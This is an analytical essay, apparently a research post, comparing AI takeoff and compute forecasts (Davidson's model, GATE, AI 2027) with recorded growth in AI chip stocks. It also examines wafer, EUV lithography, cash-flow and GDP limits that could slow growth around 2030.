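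All of these limits appear in the model that Tom Davidson described in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), published by Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. His best guess was that the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. For the largest training run it is

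effective compute = *a* × *v* × *E* × *f*

where *a* is algorithmic efficiency, *v* is computing power per dollar, *E* is world spending on chips and *f* is the fraction of the world's computing power that the run uses.

According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, capital, labor and effective compute together produce goods, hardware research and software research in each step of Davidson's simulation. The results determine how much computing power and automation the next step will have, so growth speeds up as AI takes over more tasks. Davidson's median estimate for the whole transition was about three years.

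He also guessed that running one human-level AI would take 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second with 2020 algorithms. At full rated speed, the 20 million H100e delivered by the end of 2025 could run about 4 million such AIs. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more.

### Davidson's values against the record

In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson called his investment forecasts "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He gave growth as instantaneous rates, so his 22% compounds to *e*<sup>0.22</sup>, or 1.25x a year. The table converts his rates to annual factors.

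| Input | Davidson's value | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock in 2022 | About 0.3 million H100e | 0.3 to 0.5 million | Near |
| AI chip market before investors react | 1.35x a year | About 2.1x a year, 2022 to 2025 | Far too low |
| Chip production after investors react | 1.25x a year (range 1.1x to 1.5x) | Nvidia's dies: 3.1x in 2024, 2.0x in 2025 | Too low so far |
| Computing power per dollar | About 1.26x a year at first | 1.40x a year, 2023 to 2025 | Near, somewhat low |
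| Largest run's share of the stock | 2.1x or 3x a year after investors react | About 1.7x a year since 2022 | Too high so far |

The starting stock came from Drew Lohn, co-author of *AI and Compute*. He estimated that the world's discrete GPUs, including gaming cards, could perform about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations a year running continuously. That is 320,000 H100e at the H100's 8-bit speed, or twice as many at its 16-bit speed. Davidson warned that the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. Lohn's figure agrees with Epoch AI's count partly by luck, because Epoch AI leaves out gaming cards. Adding the processors in phones and computers would have raised Lohn's figure tenfold.

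Davidson put the AI chip market at about $20 billion and cited extrapolations in which it grew 15-fold to $300 billion by 2030. Spending on accelerators reached $196 billion in 2025, and Nvidia's results suggest it will pass $300 billion in 2026.

Davidson expected production to speed up once governments and large companies "wake up" to AI's economic value. In the model, this happens when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Nobody can measure that share directly, but capital spending close to $1 trillion a year suggests that investors have already reacted. For the period after "wake up", Davidson averaged the growth rates suggested by TSMC's revenue, wartime munitions production and the time needed to build a chip factory. He said he would be surprised if production doubled in less than 21 months, but Nvidia's shipments of processor dies doubled in about 12 months in 2025.

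His rate could still be right for a later stage. He gave little weight to the AI chip market's rapid growth because he thought AI chips were displacing other products on existing production lines. AI chips used only about 10% of advanced logic output in 2025, so growth by displacement can continue for a while. Once AI chips take up most of the output, their number can grow only as fast as manufacturers build factories.

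Davidson fitted a rule to past data in which each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces *r* doublings of computing power per dollar. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending grew 5.4% a year and the computing power per dollar of GPUs grew 28%, so *r* = 28 / 5.4 = 5.2. If cumulative spending grew 17% a year, computing power per dollar would grow 88%, a doubling about every nine months. But a faster-growing research budget takes years to change the cumulative total much, so Davidson expected a doubling only every three years at first. That is about 1.26x a year, close to the 1.25x a year gained between the A100 and the GB200.

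Davidson thought a single training run could use at most about 10% of the world's computing power in a year, for example 30% of all chips for four months. In 2022, the largest public run used about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 0.01% of that year's total. A run of 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which a cluster of 100,000 H100s could have completed in 2025, would have used about 0.05% of the 2025 total. The share could still rise almost 200-fold before reaching his limit.

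Multiplying his rates for chip production and computing power per dollar gives growth of about 1.6x a year, while actual additions have grown 2.5x a year since 2024. Even the top of his range for production gives only 1.9x. At 1.6x a year from his 2022 starting point, the stock would have reached 20 million H100e around 2030 or 2031, about five years later than it did.

Correcting this would shorten the transition, though by less than that gap suggests. In Davidson's simplified version of the model, which leaves out AI automation, effective compute grows about 2.5x a year once *f* stops rising. At that rate, the last thousandfold increase takes 7.5 years, compared with 5.4 years if spending on chips grows 1.8x a year instead of 1.25x. AI automation shortens the transition about 2.5-fold in his simulations, so the difference in the full model is probably closer to one year than two.

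The growth of chip production is not among the seven parameters that Davidson found most important for takeoff speed. The amount of computation needed to train human-level AI ranks first. When he lowered his median estimate of that amount from 10<sup>36</sup> to 10<sup>31</sup> operations, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034.

### GATE and later models

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy, takes hardware costs as inputs and calculates the growth of the accelerator stock. In the model, a hypothetical planner divides the economy's output among consumption, chips, research and other investment to maximize the value of consumption over time.

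The starting point is an H100 that costs $30,000 and performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, or roughly 10<sup>18</sup> operations a year per dollar. By 2025 the average price of accelerators had fallen to about $14,000 per H100e. *GATE*'s starting cost is therefore too high for chips alone, but reasonable if it also has to cover servers, networking and buildings. Computing power per dollar, *H*, then improves with research spending *I*:

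growth rate of *H* = *θ* × *H*<sup>−*φ*</sup> × *I*<sup>*λ*</sup>

The constant *θ* sets how productive research is, and *λ* sets how strongly progress responds to more spending. A positive *φ* means each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better hardware helps only with new purchases, whereas better algorithms make every existing chip more useful.

The planner also pays more per unit of computing power when it expands quickly, because the supply chain cannot keep up. The opposite seemed to happen in 2025, when additions grew 2.7x while the cost per H100e fell, because buyers were switching to Blackwell. The memory shortage of 2026 fits this assumption much better. The model also assumes that hardware depreciates rapidly, which fits 2026 less well because H100 rents rose.

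Greenblatt, who reviewed the model, found its 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median expectation for takeoff. He could not tell which parameters caused the difference, so his criticism does not show that the hardware assumptions are too cautious.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, treats hardware more simply in its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025. Experiments in the model require both chips and coding work by people or AIs. The leading developer's computing power is a forecast supplied as an input, and the model assumes that AI does not speed up the design or production of chips. An error in the forecast therefore passes directly into the results, and investment in the model cannot rise to offset it.

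In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill focus on the effects that the AI Futures Model leaves out. They distinguish a software feedback loop from a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more of them. They argue that the two hardware loops would start more gradually than the software loop but could eventually become very fast.

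Chips take time to design and memory plants take time to build, which supports the gradual start. A better design also takes time to change the stock, because the older chips get no faster. If the stock were growing 2.5x a year and every new chip from January were twice as powerful, the stock's total computing power in December would be only 1.6 times what it would otherwise have been.

### How the growth rate changes a forecast date

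Suppose a scenario requires a stock of *X*, and the stock today is *S*. If the stock grows by an annual factor *g*, the wait in years is

*t* = ln(*X* / *S*) / ln *g*

The table shows when the stock would reach 2 billion H100e, a hundredfold increase from 20 million at the end of 2025.

| Annual factor | Source of the rate | Years for a hundredfold rise | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25x | AI 2027's forecast | 5.7 | September 2031 |
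| 2.5x | Growth in additions since 2024 | 5.0 | January 2031 |
| 3.3x | Epoch AI's first estimate, from 2022 | 3.9 | November 2029 |

A projection that used the 3.3x rate, which includes the 2023 surge, would reach the target 14 months earlier than one that used 2.5x.

Errors in the starting stock matter much less than errors in the growth rate. At 2.5x a year, a stock 10% larger shortens the wait by about five weeks, while an annual factor 10% higher shortens it by almost six months, because the growth error compounds every year. For small errors of equal percentage, the growth error moves the date about *t* times as far, where *t* is the number of years to the target, so the starting stock matters more only when the target is less than a year away. Doubling the stock shortens the wait by nine months. AI 2027's 23% overestimate of the 2024 stock shortened it by less than three months.

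### The leading developers' share

Takeoff models usually need the computing power of one leading developer, which can grow much faster than the world's. Epoch AI published estimates for five developers in September 2026, covering both rented and owned chips.

| Developer | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
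| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that were running, assuming installation takes one quarter. The rest ran other companies' AI models, advertising and recommendation systems, and other workloads.

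Epoch AI estimates from power capacity that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, or 4.1x a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Its other estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending and rental prices, is nearly the same for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million H100e, but higher for the end of 2024, at 506,000 instead of 384,000. By that estimate, OpenAI's computing power grew only 3.2x in 2025, barely faster than the world's stock.

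Anthropic's compute probably grew even faster in 2025, from about 209,000 H100e to 1.19 million, but the evidence is weaker. The later figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI described Anthropic's capacity to investors. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Its research computing therefore grew more slowly than its total, so a model that applies the 4x rate to experiments will overstate how many OpenAI could run.

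A developer's share of the world's computing power also can't rise forever. If the developer's computing power grows by a factor *h* each year and the world's by *g*, its share is multiplied by *h*/*g* each year. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading developers that together hold 20% and grow 4x a year while the world grows 3x. They would hold about 80% within five years. If the world grew only 2.5x a year, they would reach 80% in about three years.

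Once developers' share of the world's computing power stopped rising, their growth would have to fall to about the world's rate. If a developer grew 4x a year for three years and 2.5x a year after that, a thousandfold increase would take six years, compared with five if the 4x rate continued. A model that extends the faster rate is therefore nearly right for the first few years and increasingly wrong afterwards. For developers to keep growing 4x a year without a rising share, world spending on chips would have to grow about 2.9x a year, compared with 1.6x in 2025, even if computing power per dollar kept improving 1.4x a year.

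### Whether computing power or ideas limit progress

How much this record matters depends on what limits AI research. If researchers have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them, the number of chips determines how fast research advances. If good ideas are scarce, many AI researchers could make rapid progress with the chips they already have.

Davidson's model includes physical computing power as an input to software research because adding researchers cannot fully make up for running too few experiments. Progress might also stall if researchers had to repeat training runs that last several months. But he thinks it more likely than not that human-level AI could set off accelerating progress through software alone. He estimated that the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about once a year. He expected the next doubling to take a month or less with enough human-level AIs to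 raise research effort more than tenfold.

The evidence so far doesn't show how much a tenfold larger research staff could have achieved with the same chips. *GATE* cites evidence that the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved every 9 to 16 months, so better algorithms have contributed a great deal. But researchers found those algorithms while their supply of chips was also growing quickly. OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs, which shows that experiments are valuable.

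In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker explore the case in which software progress depends on hardware. They study the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. This length and training compute had both grown at roughly constant rates since 2019. Assuming that investment in computing power also drives better algorithms, they conclude that the growth of task length must be proportional to the growth of computing power.

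If the growth of computing power slows as OpenAI projects, AI completes month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. This result depends heavily on the assumed link between computing power and algorithms, an assumption that rules out accelerating progress through software alone. Steady improvement in computing power and algorithms over the same years is weak evidence for the link, since the trends would look the same if better algorithms had come from a growing number of researchers.

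The table shows how much the assumption matters by giving the time needed for a hundredfold increase in effective compute. In the second column, algorithms improve 2.5x a year, the fast end of the range *GATE* cites, regardless of what happens to hardware. In the third, they improve at the same rate as computing power grows.

| Growth in computing power | Algorithms improve 2.5x a year | Algorithms keep pace with hardware |
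|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | 3.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 2.25x a year | 2.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 2.5x a year | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 3.3x a year | 2.2 years | 1.9 years |

The two assumptions give dates within a few months of each other if computing power grows by 2.25x to 3.3x a year, the range of most published estimates. If growth falls to 1.5x a year, the dates differ by more than two years. The dispute over ideas and experiments therefore has little effect on forecasts for the next few years unless the stock's growth slows sharply from its recent pace.

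## Whether growth will slow around 2030

Growth in the stock of AI chips could slow sharply, because much of it now comes from shifting resources from other uses to AI. AI chips are taking over factory capacity that used to serve phones and computers, and AI spending is taking up a rising share of companies' cash and of GDP. No share can exceed 100%, and most will stop rising well before that. Once AI's share of a resource stops rising, AI's use of that resource can grow only as fast as the resource itself.

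Let *s* be AI's present share and *c* the highest share it can reach. If AI's use grows by a factor of *g* each year and the total supply by *m*, the share reaches its ceiling after

*t* = ln(*c* / *s*) / ln(*g* / *m*)

years, and growth in AI's use then falls from *g* to *m*.

### The reserve of advanced wafers

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's advanced logic output for their 2025 accelerators, or roughly 400,000 of the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers that Epoch AI estimates were produced. If all of those wafers went to AI accelerators, the supply for AI would be 8.3 times as large (1/0.12). Reallocating wafers from other chips can't increase supply beyond that, so faster growth now only means reaching the limit sooner.

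AI 2027 projects that AI chip production will grow 1.65x a year and total advanced chip output about 1.15x. At those rates, AI's share of that output would be 25% in 2027 and 51% in 2029, and would reach 100% after 5.9 years, in 2031. The table shows how the time to reach 100% depends on both growth rates.

| Growth in AI's wafer use | Total output grows 1.07x | Total grows 1.15x | Total grows 1.25x | Total grows 1.15x, AI's share stops at 50% |
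|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x a year | 7.9 years | 10.8 years | 18.7 years | 7.3 years |
| 1.65x a year | 4.9 years | 5.9 years | 7.6 years | 4.0 years |
| 2x a year | 3.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.5 years | 2.6 years |

Nvidia's output of processor dies doubled in 2025. If AI's total wafer use kept doubling, the reserve would run out in 2029, or in early 2028 if AI's share were capped at 50%. If AI's starting share were 10%, as Epoch AI later estimated, instead of 12%, the reserve would last only about half a year longer at AI 2027's rates.

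A share of 100% is unrealistic because phones and laptops also need advanced chips, and AI data centers need general-purpose processors. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that TSMC would rather give Amazon wafers for its general-purpose processors than for Trainium, because TSMC expects steadier demand for the processors.

The reserve may also be smaller than 12% suggests. Patel argued that no more capacity could be taken from phones and PCs, since Nvidia was already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. His interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would use more than 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity by 2027. Both estimates could be right, because Epoch AI's 12% covers the 3- to 5-nanometer processes together, in a year when Nvidia's accelerators still used the older of these. Designers of AI chips could move some of them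 back to older lines, but they would get less computing power from each wafer.

Better chips partly offset slower growth in wafer use. If computing power per square millimeter keeps growing 1.35x a year, annual additions of computing power would still grow about 1.55x a year once growth in wafer use slowed to 1.15x.

AI 2027 projects that wafer limits will slow growth in chip production from 1.65x to around 1.25x a year after 2027. If chips keep improving at the same rate, the computing power added each year would then grow 1.7x annually. But at AI 2027's rates, AI would be using only a quarter of advanced wafer output by then. A slowdown that early requires other customers to keep most of their wafers, or AI chips to be concentrated on one manufacturing process, as Patel describes.

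### ASML's lithography machines

Total wafer output depends on how many extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines the factories have. Each pass through a machine prints one layer of a chip's pattern across a whole wafer. Patel estimated how many machines it takes to supply one gigawatt of data centers with Nvidia's Rubin chips. The processors need about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometers, each with 20 EUV passes, or 1.1 million passes. Another 6,000 wafers at 5 nanometers and 170,000 memory wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million passes.

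A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time completes about 590,000 passes a year. Supplying one gigawatt a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines. Patel estimated that factories already had 250 to 300 machines and expected them to have about 700 by the end of the decade. Those 700 machines could supply 200 gigawatts a year if they made only AI chips.

ASML has since planned a faster expansion. In July 2026 it said it would raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028 (ASML 2026). The table shows what this implies for its standard EUV machines, called low-NA. It leaves out the newer high-NA model, which prints finer patterns but which TSMC does not plan to use until 2030 or 2031. The figures for 2025, 2027 and 2028 come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

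| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | Shipped |
| 2026 | About 65 | Planned |
| 2027 | About 85 | Planned |
| 2028 | About 110 | Under consideration |

Patel had expected ASML to make 80 machines in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, so the new plan is about two years ahead of his forecast. But if output stayed at 110 a year in 2029 and 2030, factories would have 730 to 780 machines at the end of the decade, at most 11% more than Patel's 700. The number in use would grow about 1.22x a year.

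Faster machines will add to this. A model due in early 2027 processes up to 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than its predecessor, and ASML sells upgrades for machines already in use. But future chips may need more passes per wafer. Production of advanced wafers therefore looks able to grow by about 1.25x a year, but not by 1.65x.

ASML can also fall short of its plans. According to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, the company once aimed for a capacity of 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, about twice the number it shipped. A lack of orders is unlikely to limit its output now. Customers are already ordering for 2028 and asking about 2030, and ASML expects demand to exceed its planned output in 2027 and 2028.

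Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to a scenario about Europe's place in AI, attributes its projected slowdown mainly to these machines. Annual growth in the world's AI computing capacity would fall from about 2.2x now to 1.25x by 2031, while the total would rise from roughly 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts in 2031.

The number of machines would not by itself slow growth that much. Europe 2031 calculates that about 700 machines could produce chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031. Its forecast is close to the limit only if AI gets half of the machines' time, which would lower the limit to 390 to 430 gigawatts. With three quarters of the time, the limit would be 585 to 650 gigawatts. The forecast therefore depends as much on how many wafers go to other customers as on how many machines ASML supplies. It also allows for shortages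 of packaging and memory.

Growth in gigawatts also understates growth in computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt. AI 2027 projects that the power needed for each H100e will fall from 1 kilowatt in 2024 to 0.55 in 2027. If that improvement continued, 1.25x growth in gigawatts would mean about 1.5x growth in H100e.

### Cash and debt

The five hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing about 70% a year. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, was growing 23% a year. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

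The five companies' combined spending overtook their cash flow on time or slightly early, in the second quarter according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). In the third quarter, they spent $230 billion and generated $199 billion, according to Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026). Only Microsoft still paid for its investment out of cash flow. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta's spending exceeded its cash flow that quarter, a year earlier than Epoch AI's trend implied.

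The companies can cover the difference from savings, by borrowing or by selling shares. Sales of AI-related dollar bonds, including other companies' bonds, reached about $419 billion by mid-October, roughly 90% more than in all of 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder.

The next table extends Epoch AI's two growth rates from the third quarter of 2026.

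| Quarter | Capital spending | Operating cash flow | Share of spending not covered by cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | $230 billion | $199 billion | 13% |
| Third quarter of 2027 | $391 billion | $245 billion | 37% |
| Third quarter of 2028 | $665 billion | $301 billion | 55% |

By late 2028, the gap between capital spending and cash flow would be $364 billion in a single quarter, nearly as much as all the AI-related dollar bonds sold in the first nine and a half months of 2026. If investors refused to finance a rising share of capital spending, it could grow only as fast as cash flow. With spending growing 23% a year and computing power per dollar improving 1.4x a year, the amount of computing power added annually would grow about 1.7x a year.

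Recorded growth does not yet show spending approaching that rate. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) finds that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Their plans for the year total $720 billion to $740 billion, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it lacked money.

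### The share of GDP

Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If computing power per dollar improves 1.4x a year, spending has to grow 1.8x a year for additions to the world's stock to keep growing 2.5x a year. The table shows when US investment would reach 5% and 10% of GDP at that rate and at two slower ones, if GDP grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

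| Growth in spending | Reaches 5% of GDP | Reaches 10% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8x a year | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| 1.5x a year | Late 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| 1.3x a year | Early 2032 | 2035 |

All private investment in the United States, including houses, factories and offices, is a little under a fifth of GDP. If spending on computing reached 10% of GDP, it would equal more than half of that total. That could happen only if AI had already become very profitable or if other investment shrank. Spending is therefore unlikely to keep growing at its present rate until 2030 unless AI also speeds up economic growth. Electricity could also become a limit, since the power capacity of the largest AI data center has been doubling every ten months.

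S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) forecasts that spending growth will slow much sooner. It projects that the AI infrastructure market, which includes software and cloud services as well as hardware, will grow from $337 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2030. That averages 28% a year, but growth is faster in the earlier years. The market passes $1 trillion in 2029, so it grows by about 20% at most in 2030.

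S&P Global's forecast already looks low. Its total of $4.8 trillion for 2025 to 2030 leaves at most about $2.3 trillion for 2026 through 2028, or roughly $750 billion a year. Nvidia alone would earn about $741 billion in the year to January 2028 if it grew 75%, as it forecasts. AMD's forecast of $1.4 trillion for 2030 is also higher than S&P Global's, even though AMD's covers a narrower market.

### Reasons the slowdown could come later

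High prices give manufacturers a strong reason to build more factories. A gigawatt of AI data centers costs about $50 billion, by Patel's estimate, while the 3.5 EUV machines needed to make its chips in a year cost about $1.2 billion. Buyers could pay ASML and its suppliers far more for faster expansion without adding much to the cost of a data center.

Patel doubts that more money would help quickly, because the machine's light source, optics and moving stages come from specialized supply chains that take years to expand. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, compared with less than a year for some data centers. A factory approved in late 2026 would open around 2029 or later. It could make a slowdown after 2030 milder but would do little to prevent one before then.

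Revenue from AI could pay for further growth. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Before that jump, investors had arranged much of the nearly $50 billion of debt for its chips and data centers. Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

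The terms of that debt show some limits to investors' confidence. Investors lent most of the money for Anthropic's TPUs, $24 billion, at 5.75% with a guarantee from Broadcom, but charged 8.5% on $4.5 billion without one. The loans without a guarantee also rank behind the others for repayment, which explains part of the difference in rates. Google gives similar support to the data-center loans, even though its parent is now spending more than its cash flow. If AI revenue disappointed, the borrowers and their guarantors could get into financial trouble at the same time.

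The hyperscalers' revenue has not yet closed their funding gap. In July, Apollo (2026) reported that analysts had raised their forecasts of the companies' cash flow for the next five years, but raised those of capital spending by more.

AI could also help design better chips, but AI 2027 projects that this will make the average new chip only about 9% more efficient in 2027. To offset a fall in production growth from 1.65x to 1.25x, chip efficiency would have to improve 1.78x a year instead of 1.35x. That would require new designs every year and factories able to make them.

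Forecasters have also predicted limits too early. TSMC's chairman warned in 2023 against extrapolating a short-term frenzy, and UBS suggested in February 2024 that Nvidia's growth might be about to peak. AI 2027 reduced its estimate of packaging growth to 1.65x shortly before the number of packaged wafers doubled. S&P Global has just raised its forecast for the market through 2030 by 25%.

This record is a good reason to distrust a precise date for the slowdown. It is weaker evidence that growth can continue at 2.5x a year, because packaging lines had been small and TSMC could multiply them within a year or two. Advanced wafer output, by contrast, already depends on hundreds of EUV machines, and all the machines ASML plans to make in 2027 would add only about a quarter to the number in use.

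### Forecasts of rapid progress before 2030

Some forecasters think transformative AI is most likely to arrive before 2030, partly because computing power is growing unusually fast now. A slowdown around 2030 would support that view. If a forecaster considers each further doubling of computing power equally likely to be enough for a milestone, the chance of reaching it in a given year is proportional to the number of doublings that year, which is the base-2 logarithm of the annual growth factor.

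Additions to the stock would grow about 1.7x a year if chip production grew 1.25x a year, or if spending grew only as fast as cash flow. If the stock's growth fell from 2.5x to 1.7x a year, a tenfold increase would take 4.3 years instead of 2.5, and the yearly chance of reaching the milestone would fall by about 42%.

Growth in the stock would slow more gradually than growth in additions. If annual growth in additions dropped at once from 2.5x to 1.7x, the stock would still double in the first year and grow about 1.9x in the second. The leading developers' supply of accelerators could also keep growing faster than the total stock for a while if they took a larger share of it.

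A forecaster who expected the milestone by 2030 and did not see it should therefore expect a longer remaining wait, but has no reason to rule out the 2030s. The date of the slowdown matters as much as its size. Two more years of growth at 2.5x a year would multiply the stock by 6.3, while two years at 1.7x would multiply it by 2.9. In the wafer calculation, lowering the growth of AI's use from 2x to 1.65x a year can by itself move the end of the reserve from 2029 to 2031. If AI can improve its own software rapidly without more chips, a hardware slowdown would have much less effect on any of these dates.
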